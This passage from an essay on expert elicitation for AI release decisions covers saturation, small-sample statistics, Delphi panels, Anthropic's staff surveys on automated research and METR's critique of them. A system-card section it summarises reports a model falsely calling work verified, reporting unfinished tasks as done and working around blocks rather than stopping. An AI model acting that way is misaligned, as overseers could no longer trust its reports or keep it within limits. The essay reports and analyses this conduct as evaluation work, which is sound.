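| 60 women in Kenya and South Africa, on HIV risk | 9 | 64% | 12 | 69% |

Confirming each stopping point takes two more interviews. In the last study, which included people from two countries, interviewing typically stopped with almost a third of the codes not yet found, even under the strict rule. A developer's experts may be more varied than that group, since a biologist, a security engineer and a product manager have less in common through their work than two mothers have through motherhood.

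Other studies also cast doubt on any single number. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* cites one that needed an average of 8 interviews to find 80 per cent of its themes and 16 (range 11 to 26) to find 90 per cent. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, distinguish the point at which researchers have heard of every issue from the point at which they understand the issues. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to any use of saturation to justify sample size in thematic analysis. One reason for doubt is that analysts write the codes themselves. If the codes are broad, such as "safety" and "commercial pressure", two interviews may be enough to cover them all.

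Saturation is also a poor goal when the developer is looking for a rare insight. If 55 per cent of experts hold a view, six interviews have a 99 per cent chance of including someone who holds it. If 10 per cent hold it, a researcher needs 29 interviews for an 80 per cent chance of hearing it from at least two people. Both figures assume a random sample from a large population, so a small expert pool needs a different calculation. If one person in a pool of 20 has noticed a fault and the developer interviews 12, there is a 40 per cent chance of missing that person, and the simplest remedy is to interview all 20.

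Twelve experts may still leave some judgements unmentioned. In the grid study of human control over weapons, 26 of the 137 clear constructs came from only one expert each. Good–Turing estimation uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new, which here is 26 ÷ 137, or about 19 per cent. At about eleven constructs per person, a thirteenth expert would add about two that nobody had mentioned. This estimate is rough because one person's constructs are not independent of each other. *Gridsampler* (Heckmann and Burk, 2017) offers a simulation tool for estimating how many grids a study needs.

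Stopping too early within a single interview carries the same risk. Yorke asked the science teachers which of their constructs mattered most to them. In 8 cases the answer had come up in the first third of the interview, and in 16 it had come up in the last third.

### What a small count can show

In one of Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, none of 18 people said yes, and in another, five of 16 did. For the first survey, the confidence interval formula in the opening table gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that a sample of 18 leaves no uncertainty about the wider group.

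If a share p of all similar people would say yes, the chance that 18 of them all say no is (1 − p)¹⁸. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.153. So if none of 18 say yes, up to about 15 per cent of similar people might still say yes.

For five of 16, the simple formula gives 9 to 54 per cent. Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups, includes every share that would make five out of 16 an unsurprising result. With z = 1.96:

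(share + z²/2n ± z × √(share × (1 − share)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The result is roughly 14 to 56 per cent, so the survey is compatible with anywhere from one in seven colleagues to just over half of them holding the view.

These intervals assume that the people asked are a random sample of a large population. When the expert pool is small, asking a large share of it reduces the uncertainty. The margin of error is multiplied by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the size of the pool and n is the number asked. For 10 people out of 20, that is √(10 ÷ 19), or about 0.73. If five of the ten say yes, the margin falls from 31 percentage points either way to 22, which gives a range of 28 to 72 per cent.

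That improvement still depends on the ten who reply being a random sample, and in a company they seldom are. The people who don't reply may be the busiest, or the most worried. Without assuming anything about them, the developer knows that between 5 and 15 of the 20 would say yes, or 25 to 75 per cent. Assuming random sampling barely narrows that range, and a few reminder emails would narrow it more. If all 20 answer, there is no sampling error, though some of them might answer differently next month.

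All these intervals describe what people believe, not whether the belief is true. If all 18 people asked think that a model can't do something, the interval for the share of their colleagues who would disagree runs from 0 to about 15 per cent, even if the model has already done it.

### Panels: private answers and discussion

When there are few experts, a developer may want them to discuss their judgements. But if the most senior person speaks first, the others may adjust their answers to match. The Delphi method, which was originally used to forecast technology, is meant to prevent this by having panel members answer privately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the members then revise their answers, often over several rounds. Researchers typically declare a consensus when 70 or 80 per cent agree.

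*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) lists several problems with Delphi studies. Some panels have had more than a hundred members, and some studies have lost over 90 per cent of their members between rounds. Answers drift towards the average and lose the conditions that experts attached to them. The facilitator who writes the summary also influences what the panel thinks it has said. In a panel of ten colleagues, members may recognise one another's opinions even if the answers are anonymous. A 70 per cent majority in such a panel can also become unanimous if the three dissenters lose patience and stop replying.

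Speed and Metwally's own version uses six senior experts, a single round and Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent. Both researchers worked at Google during the study. They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus statements from evidence available at the time. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 points (95 per cent), but the discussion section gives 84 per cent of 32 points for the same test. Gemini and six sleep specialists then answered 20 questions about insomnia, and Gemini's answer was on the same side as the majority's on 19. The exception was a question about a class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed based on short-term results while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data.

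Two panels of six experts answered questions about endurance and strength training. The endurance panel reached consensus on 132 of 143 items (92 per cent). The strength panel was reported to have reached strong consensus on 60 items, "conditional" consensus on 94 and "operational" consensus on 5. These add up to all 159 items, although the text mentions a few without consensus. An item could count as conditional when the experts' ratings differed but their written reasons seemed compatible, and one facilitator decided whether they were. Consensus on 59 per cent of the strength items therefore depended at least partly on one person's judgement. The facilitator may have been right, since "yes, if the athlete is rested" and "no, if tired" are compatible answers. But nobody else coded the answers, so there is no kappa to show whether a second coder would have agreed.

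The researchers also report that each panel reached saturation before the sixth expert. They defined saturation mainly by seven broad types of reasoning, such as "evidence-based" and "pragmatic", and by whether a new expert changed how a principle applied. The same facilitator also judged that. The reported saturation is better evidence that six people can cover the main ways of arguing about training than that a seventh would have added nothing.

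Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked a panel of security experts a question much closer to a release decision. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company if a language model helped it. They were to assume a 25 per cent chance without a model. For each of five security puzzles from a test called Cybench, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these puzzles.

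The procedure, known as the IDEA protocol, uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence rather than to reach consensus. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read, then write down a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Murray and colleagues published the estimates from before and after the discussion, including these percentages for the easiest and second-hardest puzzles.

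| Expert | Group | Easiest: before | Easiest: after | Second hardest: before | Second hardest: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 28 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | A | 28 | 29 | – | – |
| 3 | A | 35 | 28 | 40 | 55 |
| 4 | A | 27 | 28 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | B | 25 | 25.5 | 35 | 33 |
| 6 | B | 75 | 30 | – | – |
| 7 | B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 32 | 33 |

On the easiest puzzle, expert 6's estimate dropped from 75 to 30 per cent after five minutes of discussion. The discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding, since several experts misread the question at first and 75 per cent is hard to justify for a model that can solve only a seven-minute puzzle. Expert 6's private estimate for the next, harder puzzle was 25.1 per cent, which fits that explanation but would also fit if expert 6 had learned what the rest of the group considered reasonable. Expert 6 wrote no reason beside either number, so nobody can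 tell which explanation is right.

On the second hardest puzzle, discussion brought group A closer together, mostly because expert 3 moved from 40 to 55 per cent, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A concluded that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messy and that success at isolated puzzles is little guide to it. If the researchers had run only group A, they would have reported three estimates between 55 and 60 per cent, with no sign that equally qualified people given the same papers would average 33.

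The study is a small pilot. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, and two of the remaining seven have no estimates for the third and fourth puzzles. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. But a developer could easily copy two features of the design. It collects private estimates first and keeps them, and it splits even a small panel in two, which shows whether an agreement comes from the evidence or from the conversation. A developer should also require anyone who changes an estimate to write down why.

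### Disagreement as error or as information

The case for treating disagreement as error is strong when a question has one answer. Two people whose estimates of the same probability differ by 25 points can't both be right, and an average will usually be closer than a judge picked at random. Consensus theory, which Guest, Bunce and Johnson cite in support of small samples, is based on the principle that experts agree with each other more than novices do. By its calculations, as few as four highly competent people can give very accurate answers with 99.9 per cent confidence. But the theory assumes that a true answer exists and that the people are competent. If a developer judges competence by agreement, colleagues who share a mistake will seem highly competent.

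Murray and colleagues think part of the value of the exercise is finding out what experts disagree about, because the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter. Yorke makes a similar point about one person's answers over time. Kelly thought people were constantly changing, so a low retest figure may reflect a real change in the expert rather than a fault in the grid. Yorke also doubts the value of averaging grids when individuals differ so much in stability. By contrast, Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, in *A Novel Use of Honey’s Aggregation Approach*, combine several people's grids into shared group constructs.

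A developer can find out how much of its experts' disagreement is noise by comparing the intraclass correlation between reviewers with each reviewer's own retest correlation. Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.75, leaving aside differences in how harsh reviewers are overall. Then 40 per cent of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between releases, 35 per cent from differences between reviewers that are still there a month later, and 25 per cent from noise. Reviewers should discuss their lasting differences, which averaging the ratings would smooth away along with the noise.

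The next step depends on whether the disagreement is about facts or ethics. Groups A and B disagreed about whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, which researchers could test by measuring how much a model helps people with realistic tasks. The Plymouth doctors' disagreement about smokers was ethical, and no experiment would settle it. If reviewers have a similar disagreement about how much risk to users is acceptable, averaging their answers may produce a position that none of them holds. Whoever makes the release decision should hear both positions and choose between them openly.

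## Whether the judgements are accurate: staff surveys as release evidence

Experts can agree with one another, give the same answers a month later and still be wrong. A developer can measure their accuracy only by finding out the facts and comparing the judgements with them.

Reliability does put a ceiling on accuracy, because judgements that vary at random can't follow the truth closely:

highest possible correlation with the truth = √reliability

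If a reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, their correlation with the true values can be at most √0.4, or 0.63. The average of five such reviewers can reach 0.88, but if the five share errors, their average can fall far below that.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Before a launch, nobody can usually find out whether a judgement about a model is right. A developer can still ask whether the person's experience is of a sort that teaches people to judge well. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, took up that question with Gary Klein, whose fire commanders had judged well under pressure. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

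1. Regularity: the signs an expert can see have a stable connection with what happens later.
2. Feedback: the expert has practised for long enough, and learned the results quickly and clearly enough, to pick up that connection.

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because babies with an infection show subtle signs and tests soon confirm or rule it out. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, since the market price already reflects most of what they can see. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met, because people feel sure of a judgement when the story behind it is coherent.

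Release decisions meet the regularity condition unevenly. People react to flattery or rudeness in much the same way from one model to the next, so testers can draw on years of stable experience when they judge tone. The signs of a dangerous ability change much faster. Anthropic had built a set of research tasks that a model would need to manage to replace an entry-level researcher, and for a time a low score was enough to rule that out. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of them, but staff who used it still saw large gaps between its work and a new colleague's. The scores no longer distinguished models that were close to replacing an entry-level researcher from models that were far from it.

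Testers get better feedback on their judgements of a model's manner than on their judgements of its safeguards. OpenAI learned within days that users disliked the GPT-4o update, so testers who judge manner can find out fairly often whether they were right. Someone who judges whether safeguards would stop a skilled attacker may wait years to find out, and a year without a known attack is ambiguous, because attackers may not have tried or may have gone unnoticed. If the model is withheld, there is no feedback at all.

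A decision can also produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A developer that distrusts a model and tests it for three extra weeks will find more faults in it than in the models it trusted, and the doubters will think they were right.

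Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are often expert in some parts of their work and not in others, and may not notice where their expertise ends. An engineer at an AI company knows whether the model fixed a bug this morning, because they can see whether the code runs, but has no comparable experience of what the model could do after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic's staff surveys asked for both kinds of judgement at once.

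### Three surveys

Until its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a grade Anthropic calls L4. For any model that crossed the threshold, the policy required the company to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

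In November 2025 Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, and none thought it met the threshold. The company had decided to treat the threshold as uncrossed if most respondents thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job and most estimated that it sped up their own work less than threefold. This rule was lenient because it could still be met if four or five of the 18 said the model could do the job, even though that many informed people saying so would be strong evidence that it could.

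The survey counted for much more in February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, and that its finding rested primarily on the survey. Earlier surveys had gone only to the heaviest users, but this time the company included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users tend to have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that lighter users know the model less well. It set no rule in advance, but expected a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most areas of the company.

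Sixteen people judged whether better tools and three months of work could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher in their own area.

| First answer | People |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some thought the model could not handle a week-long task even with human help, and some reported very little gain in their own speed. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary lists the result as none of 16.

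The respondents also said the model had no "taste" in finding simple solutions, lost track of large codebases, and struggled to change a plan when new information arrived. Several thought it had enough raw power for the job, and one reported example was a week of L4 work finished in under a day with some human help. Their estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100.

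Anthropic ran the survey again for Claude Mythos Preview in April. One of 18 people thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50 per cent chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but did not hold one.

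By then Anthropic had moved to its newer threshold, which a model meets if it can replace the entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace them all, so a no to the old question was still useful evidence on the first half of the new threshold. It was much weaker evidence on the second half, because tools can speed up a team without replacing anyone on it. Anthropic thought a dramatic speed-up of that kind was unlikely without very broad abilities. It mainly cited the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and said the basis for that judgement was hard to make legible.

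### METR's objections

Anthropic's February Risk Report used the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the model posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it rated the importance of each objection.

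| Problem | METR's grade | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer covered everything under 50 per cent | Significant | Add an option such as "<1% chance", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Track other signs, such as spending on AI research |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Report it as missing |
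| The title and wording leaned towards "no" | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Nothing specific |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and state how long each had used the model |

The lowest option read "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had put the chance at 40 per cent, all 16 would have ticked it, and Anthropic would have reported the same none of 16 as if everyone had put the chance at zero. For Mythos Preview, if the other 13 respondents all thought a replacement within three months was impossible, the average over the 18 would be (1 × 100 + 4 × 50) ÷ 18, or 17 per cent. If the 13 thought the chance was 40 per cent, the average would be 46. Anthropic did not report what the 13 thought, and a policy meant to guard against catastrophe ought to treat 17 and 46 per cent differently,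 and neither of them as a clear no.

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the level of safeguards that the threshold was tied to, and staff were told at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling it in or out. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought mentioning the purpose was reasonable, but saw a risk that the wording would draw people towards the answer their employer seemed to expect. Some people in the choice-blindness experiments seem to have kept quiet for a similar reason.

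METR found no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five during the follow-up, though METR had read only summaries. Selective follow-up can bias a count even without pressure. Suppose that one respondent in five, whatever they ticked, had misread the question and would change sides after talking it over. Contacting only the five who gave higher answers would leave four higher answers on average. Contacting all 16 would leave about six, because about two of the other eleven would switch to a higher answer. Anthropic had a good reason to contact people whose answers contradicted each other, but it could have used the same check to find anyone who answered "unlikely" and also reported an enormous gain in productivity.

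One of the five never gave a direct answer to the main question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the resulting summary a miscount and proposed stating instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

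METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report.

METR's grades are generally sensible. Even a hundred people choosing between the same answers would have left the same gap between zero and 50 per cent, although the number of respondents is the easiest thing to criticise. Anthropic could have asked more people, as it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in a separate study of how they use Claude. Applying METR's own scale afresh, I would question its grade for the follow-up, which it called minor even though the follow-up reduced five answers out of 16 to none.

 

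### Anthropic's reasons for asking

Anthropic called the survey an initial, qualitative measure. It argued that observing how a model affects real research at the company would be cheaper, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks that the next model might clear. It published both the first and the revised answers, so outsiders could see that five people had changed their minds. It also described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the margin to the threshold was unclear.

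The company limited the damage that a wrong answer could do. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised that every later frontier model with greater abilities would get the kind of risk report that the threshold required, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It made this promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments". That is a sound response to a judgement that nobody can check, but it applies only to the risk report, and another part of the policy could still have depended on the survey.

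The survey's forecast of what three months of work could make of Opus 4.6 also went untested. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 card came out, so they had little reason to spend three months building tools around the older model. The company never found out whether the eleven or the five were right.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

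METR doubted staff's calibration because of its own trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers, who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average, supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions expected savings of nearly 40 per cent.

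The result is out of date for current tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the original study now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, rather than work without AI.

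The lesson about self-assessment has held up better. These developers had practised for years and finished tasks every day, but they got no clear feedback on how much AI changed their speed, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Anthropic's staff are in the same position when they estimate their own gains.

However, the developers overrated AI, which is awkward for METR's argument. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the model was less useful than they reported, and their doubts that it could replace a colleague were more reliable than they seemed. But judging one's own speed differs from judging whether a model could work unsupervised, and people may err in opposite directions on the two. METR still finds self-reports worth collecting, and between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools.

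### After the surveys

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, reports no staff survey in its assessment of automated research. Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion was that it had used the model extensively in its own work, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It supported this with failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses.

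| Failure | Uses, out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

In one case the model told a colleague that a revenue report was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the report failed as soon as the colleague ran it. Cases like this are better evidence than a survey answer, because someone can check the logs. But Claude searched for them, and was told to look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The card gives no matching figures for employees, and a junior researcher may also state an unchecked guess as fact in one task out of twenty.

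METR tested an early version of the same model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, so the tests could not show the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 again has no survey and again puts everyday use first. Anthropic also argued that it would have expected staff to adopt the model faster if it were a much bigger help with research than Mythos 5. As in policy capturing, the evidence is what people choose. But adoption also depends on habit, cost and how long a model has been available, so slow uptake is weak evidence about the model's ability.

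The surveys are gone but the judgement that the model "does not seem close" remains, so outsiders no longer have the counts that METR was able to criticise. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's August Risk Report still found that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approved of the report's separate accounts of absolute and added risk, but noted that its evidence stopped on 15 July, which he considered a long time ago at the current pace. He also thought the company's outside trust should have used its power to ask for an external review.

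### Better questions

Proposals published since the surveys treat staff opinion as one of several measures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list staff surveys among the easiest measures for a company to start with, and recommend using them to compare safety teams with teams that make models more capable. They want outside organisations to design the surveys, and suggest software that records how researchers spend their time, which would give a check on what people report. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask developers to report measures of what models contribute to real research, alongside test scores.

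None of this gives staff the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. A developer could supply some by asking for percentages about events that will happen or not by a fixed date, and keeping score. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Two people who both chose "below 50 per cent" might have meant 2 per cent and 45 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.2025. You can't tell much from a single forecast, since a person who says 45 per cent may be right to be unsure, but scores over fifty forecasts would show whose percentages deserve weight.

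An invented question of this type is: "We will give the model the next 20 tasks we would have given new L4 researchers, with no help after the instructions. What is the chance that the researchers' managers accept the model's work on at least 15 of them without changes by 1 March?" The question has no title that hints at an answer, and respondents don't have to guess what "drop-in replacement" means. Asking it also commits the company to running the test.

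Anthropic has run a small test of that sort in another field. For the Opus 5 card, it had models plan a protein-design project on their own, with 24 hours, a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17, and another delivered none, because the model kept checking its own work. The two models had similar scores on the automated biology tests. Three runs are too few to settle much, but they showed a difference on a long project that did not appear in those scores.

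### What the other methods would have added

Even a well-worded percentage doesn't show why a person chose it. The Opus 4.6 respondents who had "been forecasting an easier or different threshold" may have agreed with everyone else about the model and disagreed about what counts as replacing a colleague. Policy capturing can separate disagreement about the model from disagreement about the threshold. In this invented example, two staff members read descriptions of four possible models and give the percentage chance that they would call each one a replacement for an L4 researcher.

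| Described model | Respondent P | Respondent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Handles day-long tasks, always reports its checks truthfully | 70 | 10 |
| Handles day-long tasks, sometimes reports checks it never ran | 60 | 5 |
| Handles week-long tasks, always reports its checks truthfully | 90 | 60 |
| Handles week-long tasks, sometimes reports checks it never ran | 80 | 15 |

P gives truthful reporting a weight of 10, and Q gives it 25. Suppose both believe the real model handles day-long tasks and sometimes misreports its checks. P will answer "likely" and Q "unlikely", although they have noticed the same things. If a conversation moves P to "unlikely", it has changed what P means by the word, and Anthropic has learned nothing about the model. The company could avoid this by deciding whether a researcher who manages only day-long tasks would keep the job, and stating the answer in the question.

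An interview modelled on the critical decision method would start from one occasion. The person who saw a week's work finished in a day "with some human handholding" could go through the chat history with the interviewer. If the help amounted to the two or three corrections any new colleague gets, the model was closer to the threshold than the word "handholding" suggests. If the person had to notice each mistake before the model would look for it, as happened with the tutorial Mythos Preview wrote, the model was further away.

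A repertory grid would be the best way to deal with "taste". The interviewer could remove the names from eight recent pieces of work, four by the model and four by junior researchers, and ask a senior colleague to compare them in threes. Laddering might turn "lacks taste" into "writes a new function where an existing one would do", which another person can look for. The ratings would also show whether the colleague distinguishes the two groups. If the colleague rated the model's work as similar to the juniors' as the juniors' work was to one another's, the view that the model lacks taste would have come from knowing who wrote what.

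## What confidentiality allows a study to learn

Comparing a model's work with that of junior researchers would mean showing an interviewer unreleased code and telling them what a senior colleague thinks of named staff. Developers have reasons to keep both from outsiders. Most studies of release decisions have this problem, because the people with the best evidence have promised to keep it confidential. How much researchers can learn depends largely on the confidentiality agreement the interviewer signs and who will read the results.

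### What developers protect

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider what developers risk by publishing more about the models they use in-house. Rivals could learn of a new training run from figures on computing power, long before any release. A description of how staff use a model could reveal working methods, and details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get round them. The researchers suggest that developers publish summaries, give auditors or regulators the details in confidence, and delay publication where only the timing is sensitive. They concede that developers would still risk a regulator disliking what it reads.

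A release discussion can also include legal advice, news that would move a share price, and remarks about colleagues.

| What an interviewer might hear | What usually restricts it | Effect on a study |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, computing budgets | Employment contract, trade-secret law | Staff need the company's written permission |
| A security weakness nobody has fixed | Employment contract, evaluator's agreement | Researchers leave it out or wait for the fix |
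| A plan to withhold a listed company's next model | Securities law | The interviewer may not trade on it or pass it to anyone who might |
| A lawyer's advice about a launch | Legal privilege | Telling an outsider can end the protection |
| What a colleague said in a meeting | Privacy law, promises of confidence | The colleague has not agreed to take part |

Confidentiality terms usually continue after a person leaves. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms and released former staff from them.

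Securities law matters more as developers go public. Anthropic had filed its registration papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). An interviewer who learns early that a listed company will delay a flagship model has information that investors would pay for.

Interviewers generally have no legal privilege that would let them withhold interviews from a court. Researchers at Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay secret until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors demanded some of the recordings at Britain's request, and the courts ordered the college to hand over part of the material. A developer that expects lawsuits over a launch may therefore not want a transcript of its testers' doubts.

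### What whistleblower laws permit

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has barred developers from using contracts to stop certain employees reporting concerns, or punishing them for doing so. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists, academics or outside evaluators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

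In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, who can report inside the company or to an authority. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act within three months (six in some cases) or when the person disclosing has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

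A tester who finds a model slightly off would have nothing to report under either the California or the EU law. California does not include interviewers among the people staff may report to, and in the EU talking to one would usually count as going public. A study of ordinary release judgements therefore needs the company's permission. Its interviewers should still know the official reporting channels, in case a participant describes a real danger.

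### Identifying an unnamed speaker

Permission from the company doesn't stop colleagues from identifying unnamed participants by details such as role and length of service, which is called deductive disclosure. Suppose fourteen people take part in a company's release decisions, and a report describes each by one of four roles and one of two bands of service. That makes eight possible descriptions, with an average of 1.75 people for each.

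| Role | Under three years | Three years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 2 | 1 |
| Legal and policy | 1 | 2 |

A quotation from "a security reviewer with under three years' service" can only have come from one person, and two other descriptions also fit only one person each. Spreading people differently across the descriptions would not help much. If each of the eight descriptions fits somebody, at least two must fit only one person, because two people for each would take sixteen, more than there are.

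Omitting length of service leaves at least three people in each role, but what a person says can still help identify them. Everyone who attended the launch meeting knows who asked for another week of tests. Counts can also disclose individual opinions, as when a report states that all three security reviewers thought the safeguards were inadequate.

Published interview studies often describe participants in detail. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 specialists in AI safety and ethics, and lists each one's field, years of experience, sector, role and region. For 13 of the 17, no other participant has the same combination of details. The interviews were about research methods, so identification would probably do little harm, but people could lose their jobs if a study of release decisions published the same table.

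*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reveals less about the participants who had most to lose. All seven who then worked at frontier AI companies appear as "Research Scientist", with no employer named. Five of the other 18 have a description that no other participant shares, such as "Startup Founder". That matters less than it seems, because the risk of identification depends on how many people a reader could plausibly suspect. Thousands of people are startup founders, whereas a developer may have only one head of biosecurity.

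### What evaluators sign

Outside evaluators have seen more of the evidence behind developers' safety decisions than any academic interviewer. Their terms of access varied widely during 2026. When METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, the two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement. On 6 March, Anthropic sent a non-public document to a small group at METR, who could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Anthropic could have stopped publication, but it redacted nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Outsiders therefore learned how Anthropic had worded the survey, and that METR thought the wording leaned towards "no".

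The same organisation worked under different terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's evidence for METR. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

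| Work | Company's power over publication | What evaluators could say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Veto and redaction | Whether Anthropic had made any |
| METR's industry report | Redaction of its own non-public information | Noted those that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Redaction, and a public summary only | Nothing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | Veto and redaction | Stated that there were none |
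| METR's November review | Redaction of non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

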